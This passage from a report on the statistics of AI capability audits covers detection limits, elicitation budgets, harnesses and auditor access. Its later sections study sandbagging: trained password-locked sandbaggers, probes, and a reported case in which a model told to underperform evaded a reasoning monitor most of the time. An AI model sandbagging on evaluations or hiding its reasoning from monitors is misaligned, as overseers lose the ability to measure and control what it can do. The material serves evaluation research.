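For example, if one unit is a doubling of METR's time horizon and the threshold is ten hours, the audit would catch a model with a 14-hour horizon 63% of the time. The detection rate would reach 95% only for a model with a 28-hour horizon. A negative result would therefore be much better evidence that the model's horizon is below 28 hours than that it is below ten.

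The model also shows why auditors need tests well beyond the threshold. Bova and colleagues consider a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5 and tests that become very weak above 6. Even if the AI goes all the way to 10, the audit misses about 10% of crossings with a sensitivity of 2 up to that point, and about 40% with a sensitivity of 0.5. If there are no tests just above the threshold, the audit can't detect a crossing until the AI has passed the gap. METR's task set is unreliable above 16 hours, so it leaves such a gap for any threshold near or above that length.

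Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration. They assume that tests never give false positives and that danger can be measured on a single scale, and they acknowledge that both assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also could not work out the tests' sensitivities from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. An auditor can use their model to plan where to put tests, but not yet to calculate the detection limit of a real audit.

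### A null result from 153 novices

In studies of people, each participant is a trial, so trials are very expensive. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only.

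The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers used harmless materials, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

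Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and chose a sample size that would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. They later calculated that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A doubling would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a tripling to about 17%.

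The trial used a 5% significance level, so its specificity was about 95%. The likelihood ratio for a finding of "no significant difference" is the chance of missing the effect divided by the specificity, which is roughly 0.67 (0.64/0.95) for a doubling of the odds and 0.28 (0.27/0.95) for a tripling. A reader who began with a 20% probability for each effect would end at about 14% for the doubling and 7% for the tripling. The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence against both effects, because the group with language models did slightly worse. By the standard approximation, the trial would have needed about 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling.

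Other parts of the data point to a modest benefit. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with language models successfully grew cells, compared with 63% of those without. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues ran that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

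The trial was still informative about large effects. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the study found a fivefold improvement. A fivefold improvement is well outside the trial's interval. The respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result and saw one another's forecasts.

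This reassurance doesn't carry over to the models of late 2026. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), suggests running such trials about every six months to check the results of faster tests. The trial cost $1.9 million, but much of that was fixed costs, so adding another model would be fairly cheap. Novices may also get more from language models in real life than they did in the trial. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

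### Publishing what an audit could have found

Hong and colleagues published the laboratory trial's power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size, so readers can work out what it might have missed. Researchers who look for benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training, have begun to report the power of their tests too. In their work, "no evidence of contamination" may mean either that the model is uncontaminated or that the audit was too weak to detect contamination.

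Shihab and colleagues calibrate an audit before running it. They use a detector to score some questions that a model has seen and some that it hasn't, then divide the difference between the two average scores by the spread of scores on the unseen questions. The result, which they call the detector's efficacy, e, measures how well it tells the two groups apart. With m questions, the smallest contaminated share of the benchmark that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.49/(e√m). If the efficacy is 1 and the audit has 400 questions, that share is about 12%.

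An audit with 1,600 questions could detect about 6%. Quadrupling the sample therefore halves the detection limit, whereas under the rule of three it would cut the limit to a quarter. The limit falls more slowly here because the detector sometimes gives unseen questions high scores, and the auditor has to distinguish contamination from that noise. The same would happen in an audit of dangerous capabilities if its scoring often recorded false successes.

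The calibration predicted later detection rates well, but the formula worked poorly for choosing small samples. In all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues could test it properly, samples that should have given an 80% chance of detection gave between 1% and 74%, so auditors need to check power calculations. Simulating the exact test they planned to run worked better. The simulation gave a recommended sample size in eight of the nine settings and no recommendation in the ninth. With the recommended sizes, the audit reached 80% in six settings, and the results in the other two were too close to 80% to tell.

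In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) looked for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on public test questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. They examined five open models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks and found no sign of it. They then added artificial advantages of known size to their data and counted how often the audit detected them. Its main statistical interval detected a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time. However, their formal rule for declaring contamination, which also had to rule out the effects of rewording, caught it in only 5% to 11% of audits, so the same data were usually enough to detect the advantage but rarely enough to establish its cause.

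Opoku and Banahene also tested the audit on real contamination by training four small models on 100 of the questions. This raised accuracy on those questions by an average of 25 points, but it also raised accuracy on reworded versions, which the models had never seen, by 19 points. The audit compares the two, so it could detect only about six points of the effect. One model gained 18 points on the original questions and even more on the reworded ones, so the audit would have detected nothing. Adding numbers to a spreadsheet or testing more questions would not have revealed this problem, because the fault was in the comparison itself.

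## Whether the auditor can bring out what the model can do

A model's success rate depends partly on the auditor. If the auditor uses a poor harness, allows too little compute or can't get past the model's refusals, the model is less likely to succeed in every trial. Running more trials then only gives a more precise estimate of the lower rate.

Suppose a model would complete the hypothetical network attack in 10% of attempts with good tools, but in only 0.5% with the auditor's. Thirty independent runs would have a 96% chance of at least one success with the good tools and a 14% chance with the auditor's. The auditor would need about 600 runs to make up for its weak tools. But if its setup makes success impossible, for example by always stopping the model too early, more runs would not help.

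### How much the computing budget matters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on The Last Ones, a practice network that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers nine models. Seven had between five and ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and two older ones had ten attempts with up to 10 million. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

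According to OpenAI, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in the institute's range tests by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The effect on complete attacks was even greater. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

An auditor with 300 million tokens could make 30 attempts of 10 million tokens each and, on this evidence, would see no complete attack. It would report a success rate below 9.5% for a model that succeeds about 30% of the time when given 100 million tokens per attempt. Three attempts of 100 million tokens would use the same total and have about a 66% chance of at least one success.

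Shorter tasks show a milder version of the same problem. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the AI security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain took twice as many tokens as the one before. But a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs of each of 71 such tasks would cost about $3,600, so cost is a poor reason for a small token budget in tests of this length.

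McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked beyond cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than evaluators usually allow, a harness with compaction, and repeated chances to submit an answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
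| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because evaluators already allow millions of tokens on them. HealthBench's usual token budget is tiny, but a much larger one still made almost no difference. The institute thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. An audit of cyber capability therefore needs a large token budget, while a test of medical or biological knowledge may not.

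Newer models also tend to make better use of a large token budget. The institute estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, at an 80% success rate. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. An auditor who keeps the same budget from year to year will probably miss more with each generation of models. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute keeps the lower limit for its trend line to compare models over time, although this understates what they can do.

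### How much the harness matters

A large budget helps only if the harness lets the model use it, as OpenAI found when compaction improved GPT-5.5's results on its practice networks. Most published comparisons of harnesses use harmless tasks, but they show roughly how large the effect can be. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a gain of 14 to 16 percentage points for Grok 4 on a software benchmark when a harness from its developer, xAI, replaced a public one. By comparison, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another on a related benchmark when they all used the same harness.

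In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled comparison. Five models attempted 139 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and reading files, three times in each of three harnesses. One harness had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another had it write a full plan first, and the third divided the work into planning, acting and reviewing. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 28 points after Starace removed runs affected by a software fault, or by 14 points with those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only six points. The simplest harness had different browsing tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

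Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results went against this. *Beyond the Model* (2026) did find the pattern Starace expected, though on software tasks. Complex harnesses generally helped strong models less than weaker ones, because strong models could solve many of the problems with a simple harness. But some models were too weak to use a complex harness reliably.

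The two results may be compatible. In Starace's study, the most capable models depended little on the harness for easier tasks, and Opus depended on it heavily only for harder ones. Perhaps the harness matters most for tasks that a model can only just do. If so, auditors should expect large harness effects, because those are the tasks that matter most to them when a model is near the threshold.

No single harness is reliably the best. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared harnesses associated with five model families against Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, on the same 570 cases. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its associated harness than in Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower. The differences for Claude, GPT and Qwen were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

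But a model can succeed on different tasks in two harnesses even when its average scores are similar. Qwen succeeded on 75 cases only in its own harness and on 59 only in Inspect, where success on a case means succeeding in at least two of three runs. Some of this difference is chance, since there were only three runs. Still, an auditor looking for a dangerous capability can count a success in either harness, so running both will find more than running only the one with the better average.

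### What each kind of access lets an auditor rule out

When a model fails a task, an auditor needs to rule out explanations other than lack of ability, and can't check some of them without the developer's help. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that help into access to the model, information about it, and time.

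An auditor may have no access to the model before release, "black-box" access to only its inputs and outputs, or "white-box" access to everything inside it. "Grey-box" access lies between black-box and white-box, and includes some internal data and permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the auditor's own examples. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access as typical of most outside evaluations.

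| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | Explanation of a failure that it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public product | Use the model as a customer would | Very few, since safeguards and usage limits remain |
| A version without refusals, with safety filters off | Set dangerous tasks directly | The model could have done the task but refused, or a filter blocked its answer |
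| The model's written reasoning | Read how each attempt went wrong | The model misunderstood the task or gave up early |
| The probability of each possible next word | Measure how close the model came to a right answer | The model was fairly likely to succeed, but a small sample missed it |
| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model on successful examples | A little more training would bring out the ability |
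| Activations and gradients (the model's internal signals) | Look for an ability inside the model, or alter the signals to provoke it | The model has the ability, but ordinary prompts don't trigger it |

Access to a version of the model without refusals counts as black-box access, so an auditor can use that version without seeing the model's internals. Because refusals can hide an ability, this is probably the most useful access a developer can give for testing a claim about dangerous capabilities, relative to how much it discloses.

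If a model still fails after fine-tuning, poor prompting is unlikely to be the reason. If it succeeds, it may have learned the skill from the auditor's training rather than had it already. That success is still relevant if the threat is someone who steals the model and can train it in the same way. Fine-tuning also takes time and needs suitable examples, which may be scarce or dangerous to collect.

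Altering a model's internal signals might sometimes recover a hidden ability as well as fine-tuning does. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested this on "password-locked" models, which researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. An earlier comparison had found that fine-tuning could recover such abilities but that altering internal signals could not. The new method matched fine-tuning without permanently changing the model. It helps when a model withholds an ability it has, but the study doesn't show that it would make up for a missing tool or a small budget.

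Information from the developer helps an auditor interpret a low score. A low score on virology is plausible if the developer removed material on dangerous viruses from the training data, but if the data contained a lot of that material, the auditor has reason to suspect its own test. The developer's own results are also useful, but an auditor may receive anything from a yes-or-no statement that nothing in them contradicts the auditor's findings to full reports and transcripts. An auditor given only the yes-or-no statement would not know which harness produced the developer's best score.

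Charnock and colleagues consider time frames from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given an outside evaluator more than 20. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat failed runs. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for just two models in its time-horizon study.

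Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels. These levels describe only what an auditor receives, unlike the assurance levels Brundage and colleagues propose.

- Access Level 1 is black-box access, including a version without refusals, with basic information and at least 20 working days. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and details of how the developer ran its own tests. It suits models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
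- Access Level 3 adds full access to the model's internals, complete internal reports and more than 20 working days. It suits cases in which the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

Many audits of threshold claims fit the last description, yet by January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Since then, some evaluators have received employee-like access, which may come closer.

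Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, a hidden trigger in a model may be very hard to find with black-box access, even for an auditor who has all the training data, and extensive documents are of little use to an auditor who has only a week to read them.

These levels are a reasonable guide to what auditors should ask for. But Charnock and colleagues based them on existing research, expert discussions and public reports, not on measurements of how many capabilities auditors find at each level. Nobody can yet say how much moving from Level 1 to Level 2 changes an audit's sensitivity.

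### Estimating how much the audit missed

An auditor can estimate some of the gap between the score it obtained and the score a better-equipped user could get. A sensible first check is whether the token budget was large enough for the model to succeed. On cyber and software tasks, the institute finds that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. Token use varies a lot around this trend, but the trend is enough to show that 2.5 million tokens would be too few for a 20-hour attack.

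The auditor can then plot the score against the budget and see whether it is still rising at the maximum. McFadyen and colleagues subtract the score at half the maximum budget from the score at the maximum, then divide by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase in budget. If a model scores 60% with 50 million tokens and 63% with 100 million, it is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat a gain of less than one point as levelling off.

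By this measure, all ten models examined on the institute's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, the oldest model at a low score and the newest, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one. That checkpoint completed the attack in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the version the institute tested first. Some of what looks like an elicitation gap may therefore come from changes in the model.

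A flat curve shows only that more of the same kind of effort has stopped helping. On HealthBench, longer attempts added almost nothing. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget across ten attempts and counted only the best one, the share of tasks on which a model did well rose from 50% to 78%. A user would need to recognise the best answer, which is easy for computer code that can be tested and hard for medical advice. An auditor should therefore vary the number of attempts and the harness before concluding that a model has reached its limit.

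Running every test at the highest budget would be expensive, so the institute is working on ways to predict the results from cheaper runs. It found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, which suggests that an auditor could measure the gain per doubling at small budgets and extrapolate. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at about 5.4 percentage points each.

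This fails for a task like The Last Ones, where no run completes the attack until the budget reaches 30 million tokens. The number of steps completed is a better guide there because it rises long before the first complete attack.

Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra computing goes mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who cares about cost would choose roughly the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but a state that wants one success whatever the cost might spend far more.

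None of these methods will reveal that the harness itself is poor. To check this, the auditor can run its harness on a harmless public benchmark and compare the score with the best published score for the same model. Starace cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation effort and 62% with much more. An auditor that got 33% would know that its harness was missing nearly half of the problems the model could solve.

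The gap is often smaller. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that developers' reported scores for recent Claude and Gemini models were two to four points above the best results from public harnesses. This is only a rough guide to the gap on dangerous tasks, because developers may have tuned their harnesses to well-known benchmarks.

The auditor can use the estimated gap to set a safety margin. In the network audit, the developer claimed a success rate below one in ten. If the auditor thinks better tools could triple the rate, the auditor has to show a rate below one in thirty with its own tools, which takes about 90 runs without a success instead of 30. If a larger budget could lengthen a model's time horizon from 2 hours to 14, an auditor who tested only with the smaller budget should not conclude that the model is below a ten-hour threshold. A margin covers only the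 improvements the auditor has allowed for, so it gives little protection against an entirely new technique.

### Why developers limit access, and what might help

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors more access and time. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, including the size of its internal layers. An evaluator that works for several companies could unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another. Longer audits take up employees' time and may delay a release, and if the model is still changing, the version the auditor tested may be out of date.

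The security risk varies a lot with the kind of access. A thief who got a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without restrictions. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the model through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Temporary accounts and records of what each auditor did would reduce the risk further. A dedicated contact at the company and standard terms would save staff time. Charnock and colleagues consider Access Level 2 clearly feasible for the leading developers. Giving the auditor more time adds little security risk, so the objection to it is mostly commercial.

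Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but considered this infeasible at the time. For remote work, they recommend several layers of technical and legal protection, matched to the skill of the likely attacker. They also describe an arrangement that lets evaluators run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

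Auditors also need to keep their test questions private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer who hosts the model can usually see the auditor's questions, which could contaminate later tests. A developer who knows a test in detail might also prepare for it, as Volkswagen did when it programmed cars to recognise official emissions tests.

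But an audit can be less sensitive when the developer knows little about the auditor's methods. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues think deeper access and more information could often replace that help, although auditors would spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew. They also suggest using a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets, or technical protections that make one unnecessary.

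*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one such protection, which uses a secure enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Before uploading anything, the developer and the evaluator each check a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software to confirm how it will handle their data. The developer then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs the test, returns the overall scores and shuts down. The trial used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required.

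The protection works only if the software is secure and the cloud company and chip manufacturer don't work together to defeat it. In this trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators relied heavily on the chip manufacturers. The method protects test questions well, but an auditor who receives only overall scores can't read the failed attempts or improve the harness, which limits how much of the model's ability the auditor can bring out.

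### Testing what better access and more effort would find

A staged audit could measure how much access matters. An audit team would start with a week of black-box access and record its conclusion. It would then get a version of the model without refusals, then permission to fine-tune, then the developer's best harness, and record a new conclusion after each step. If the conclusion rarely changed after the first few steps, developers would have a good case for withholding the later kinds of access. Because the team would learn from the earlier stages, a separate team starting with full access would be a useful comparison.

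Auditors could test their estimates in a similar way by using lower-budget runs to predict a model's score at a high budget, publishing the prediction, and then running the high-budget test. They would need to do this in several subject areas, because the best evidence so far comes from cyber tasks, and the institute notes that METR's results suggest scores may not keep rising in the same way on all software tasks. If most predictions were accurate to within a few points, an auditor could give a negative result with a stated margin of error. If scores often jumped as they did between 10 million and 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, that margin would be too wide to clear any model near a threshold.

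## Whether a model can hide a capability from the auditor

The methods for estimating how much an audit missed all assume that the model is trying to succeed. If it is sandbagging, a larger budget or a better harness may make no difference. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for instance by suppressing dangerous knowledge it meant to remove. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do badly on safety tests. In strategic sandbagging, a model recognises a test and fails it because a high score would interfere with some goal.

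### Why more trials may not help

Running more attempts can make up for a weak harness if the model still has some chance of success, but not for consistent sandbagging, where every attempt fails for the same reason. The correlation between trials is then 1, so the design-effect formula gives an effective sample size of one, however many trials the auditor runs.

Suppose a model over the threshold would complete a task in 90% of attempts if it tried, but with probability s it sandbags every time. The probability that it fails n trials in a row is s + (1 − s) × 0.1ⁿ. Suppose also that a model below the threshold never completes the task, and that a reader starts with a 20% probability that the model is over the threshold.

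| Chance that a dangerous model sandbags (s) | Probability of being over the threshold after 1 failed trial | After 1,000 failed trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

If s is 20%, the reader learns little more from a thousand failures than from one. More trials are useful at first if the task is hard. For a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts when it tries, 30 failures would bring the probability down to 5.5%, but another 970 would lower it by less than one percentage point.

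This argument assumes that the model sandbags consistently. If a sandbagging model still completed the task once in every 100 attempts on average, an auditor who ran 1,000 attempts would almost certainly see a success, so large samples are useful against inconsistent sandbagging.

Sandbagging also undermines the checks that auditors use to judge their own elicitation. A sandbagging model's score could level off well below its true ability, no matter how large the token budget. Low scores in three different harnesses would look like three independent measurements, even though sandbagging might have caused all three.

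### The sandbagging auditing game

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a game to test how well people can detect sandbagging (Taylor et al., December 2025). A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. A "blue team" of about the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

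The red team had password-locked two of the models to make them sandbag. Each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with the password than without it, to confirm that it had the hidden ability. The other three models were benign and had to score within five points of the models they came from. The red team could give any model harmless quirks that might look suspicious. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, tic-tac-toe and hacking challenges.

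The blue team could compare each model with a small model it knew to be benign, but not with the other four, because a real auditor usually has only one model to examine. To win, it had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model no more than 50%. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee scored at least four out of seven for clarity.

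In a 40-hour practice round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, had some suspicion of the other, and accused no benign models. In the main game, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging after 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training |
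|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

After 160 hours, the blue team had classified only Oak correctly. It had accused all three benign models of sandbagging and recommended deploying only Cedar. The team was partly lucky with Oak, since it was more suspicious of Oak's reasoning scores, which were genuine, than of Oak's hacking scores. Yew was essentially the small model that the team knew to be benign, altered to look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it took Yew's ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging.

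With the extra time and access, the blue team caught Cedar and cleared Maple but wrongly cleared Oak, so it got two of the five models right. Neither score is clearly different from guessing, because tossing a coin for each model would give one or no correct answers about 19% of the time. The team may also have exaggerated its confidence, since the rules counted an accusation as correct only if the team stated at least 90% confidence.

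The game had too few sandbaggers to estimate sensitivity. The team caught one of two in each phase, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The game does show that a skilled team with more time than many outside auditors get can confidently miss a sandbagger and confidently flag an honest model.

### Training a model to show its ability

The most effective method in the game was training a model on a single correct demonstration of the test. This raised Cedar's scores at least as high as the password did. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues found after the game that it would have raised Oak's score on them by 35 points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so much of the gain from training probably came from ordinary improvement rather than recovering a hidden ability.

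Training on one demonstration restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but a large gain after training does not prove sandbagging, because some benign models' scores also rose. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test.

This ambiguity matters less to an auditor checking a capability claim, who mainly needs to know what the model can do. Baobab's gain wrongly suggested sandbagging, but it also showed that the first test had understated the model's potential.

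When correct demonstrations of a dangerous task are unavailable, the auditor has to train the model on something else, which worked less well in the game. Training Cedar on one test usually improved its scores on others, but training Oak on other tests did not raise its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore either sandbagger's performance. An auditor who tests a version that never refuses can therefore rule out refusals as the cause of a low score, but can't rule out sandbagging.

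UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says that the promising methods need deeper access than developers often give outside evaluators. Methods that relied only on the models' outputs were largely ineffective.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a more capable model might perform well on the examples it recognises as training and continue to sandbag elsewhere. The game did not test this strategy, and nobody knows how often it would work.

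### How closely the trained sandbaggers resemble real ones

Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, later discussed which team the set-up had favoured. The red team had trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about when to fail. A model that sandbagged to serve a goal of its own would probably have to do some of that reasoning during the test, where an auditor might see it. Cedar and Oak also probably had little or no concept of themselves as underperforming, which may have made them harder to catch by questioning them or examining their internal activity.

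On the other hand, a password lock may be easier to remove than a tendency that serves a model's goals, and a real sandbagger might adapt to the auditor's methods. It is therefore hard to say whether a real case would be easier or harder to catch. Both sandbaggers also came from one open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

Taylor and Bloom concede that the game did not separate sandbagging clearly enough from ordinary poor elicitation, since in both cases a model does better after some change to its prompt. They suggest that the red team should have trained the benign models to their full ability beforehand, or built sandbaggers that understood what they were doing, but a real auditor can't count on either condition.

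### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal signals, such as one that appears when the model outputs something false. The blue team built probes from examples of models playing honest and dishonest characters. The probes gave a strong, consistent signal on Cedar, the sandbagger that the team missed in the first phase, but the team did not trust the signal enough to change its conclusion.

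The team's caution was understandable, because the probes also raised false alarms on Baobab and did not work on Oak. The team discovered the fault on Oak by telling the model to underperform and checking whether the probe reacted. An auditor can use the same check, but a probe that detects instructed sandbagging may still miss sandbagging that nobody asked for.

The researchers also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which might disrupt sandbagging more than the underlying ability. In their earlier experiments, noise had typically doubled the scores of models that they had told to sandbag. When they tried it on Cedar and Oak after the game, scores rose by an average of about 9% on tests where the models were sandbagging and about 4% on tests where they were not. Such a small difference would be hard to use in a real audit.

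Work from 2026 gives little reason to think that probes have become reliable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that their performance varies between models and that they struggle to generalise across kinds of deception. An auditor would need to validate a probe on each new model, ideally with examples of that model genuinely sandbagging, which the auditor doesn't have.

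### Whether written reasoning reveals sandbagging

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these can reveal deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which prompts induced models to sandbag, and the models' written reasoning nearly always showed it. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with what the model had written under an ordinary prompt, the model gave the right answer, so the written reasoning had caused the failure rather than just explaining it afterwards.

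But models can sandbag without writing anything suspicious. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models did this 16% to 36% of the time despite an automatic monitor reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a much higher rate in an adapted version of that experiment.

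OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. Even if that monitor never raised a false alarm, finding nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.89, which is almost no evidence against sandbagging. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice had the whole transcript and caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

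Astra was following instructions in these tests, so the results show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. When OpenAI told it to sandbag and mentioned the monitor, but did not ask it to avoid detection, the monitor caught about as much as before.

Astra is also limited in what it can hide. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems that required long reasoning while it worked on software, and a monitor with the full transcript always noticed. This is reassuring about complicated plots, but much less so about sandbagging, because failing a test can take very little reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models, with a time horizon of about 31 minutes on mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

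### Apollo's test of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research tested a version of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging before its release in April 2026. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, but according to OpenAI it scored 99.6%. In two other tests, it answered everything correctly whether or not it had a reason to fail. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

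GPT-5.5's reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples where failing would have benefited the model. In some samples, it described the test as one for sandbagging or deception.

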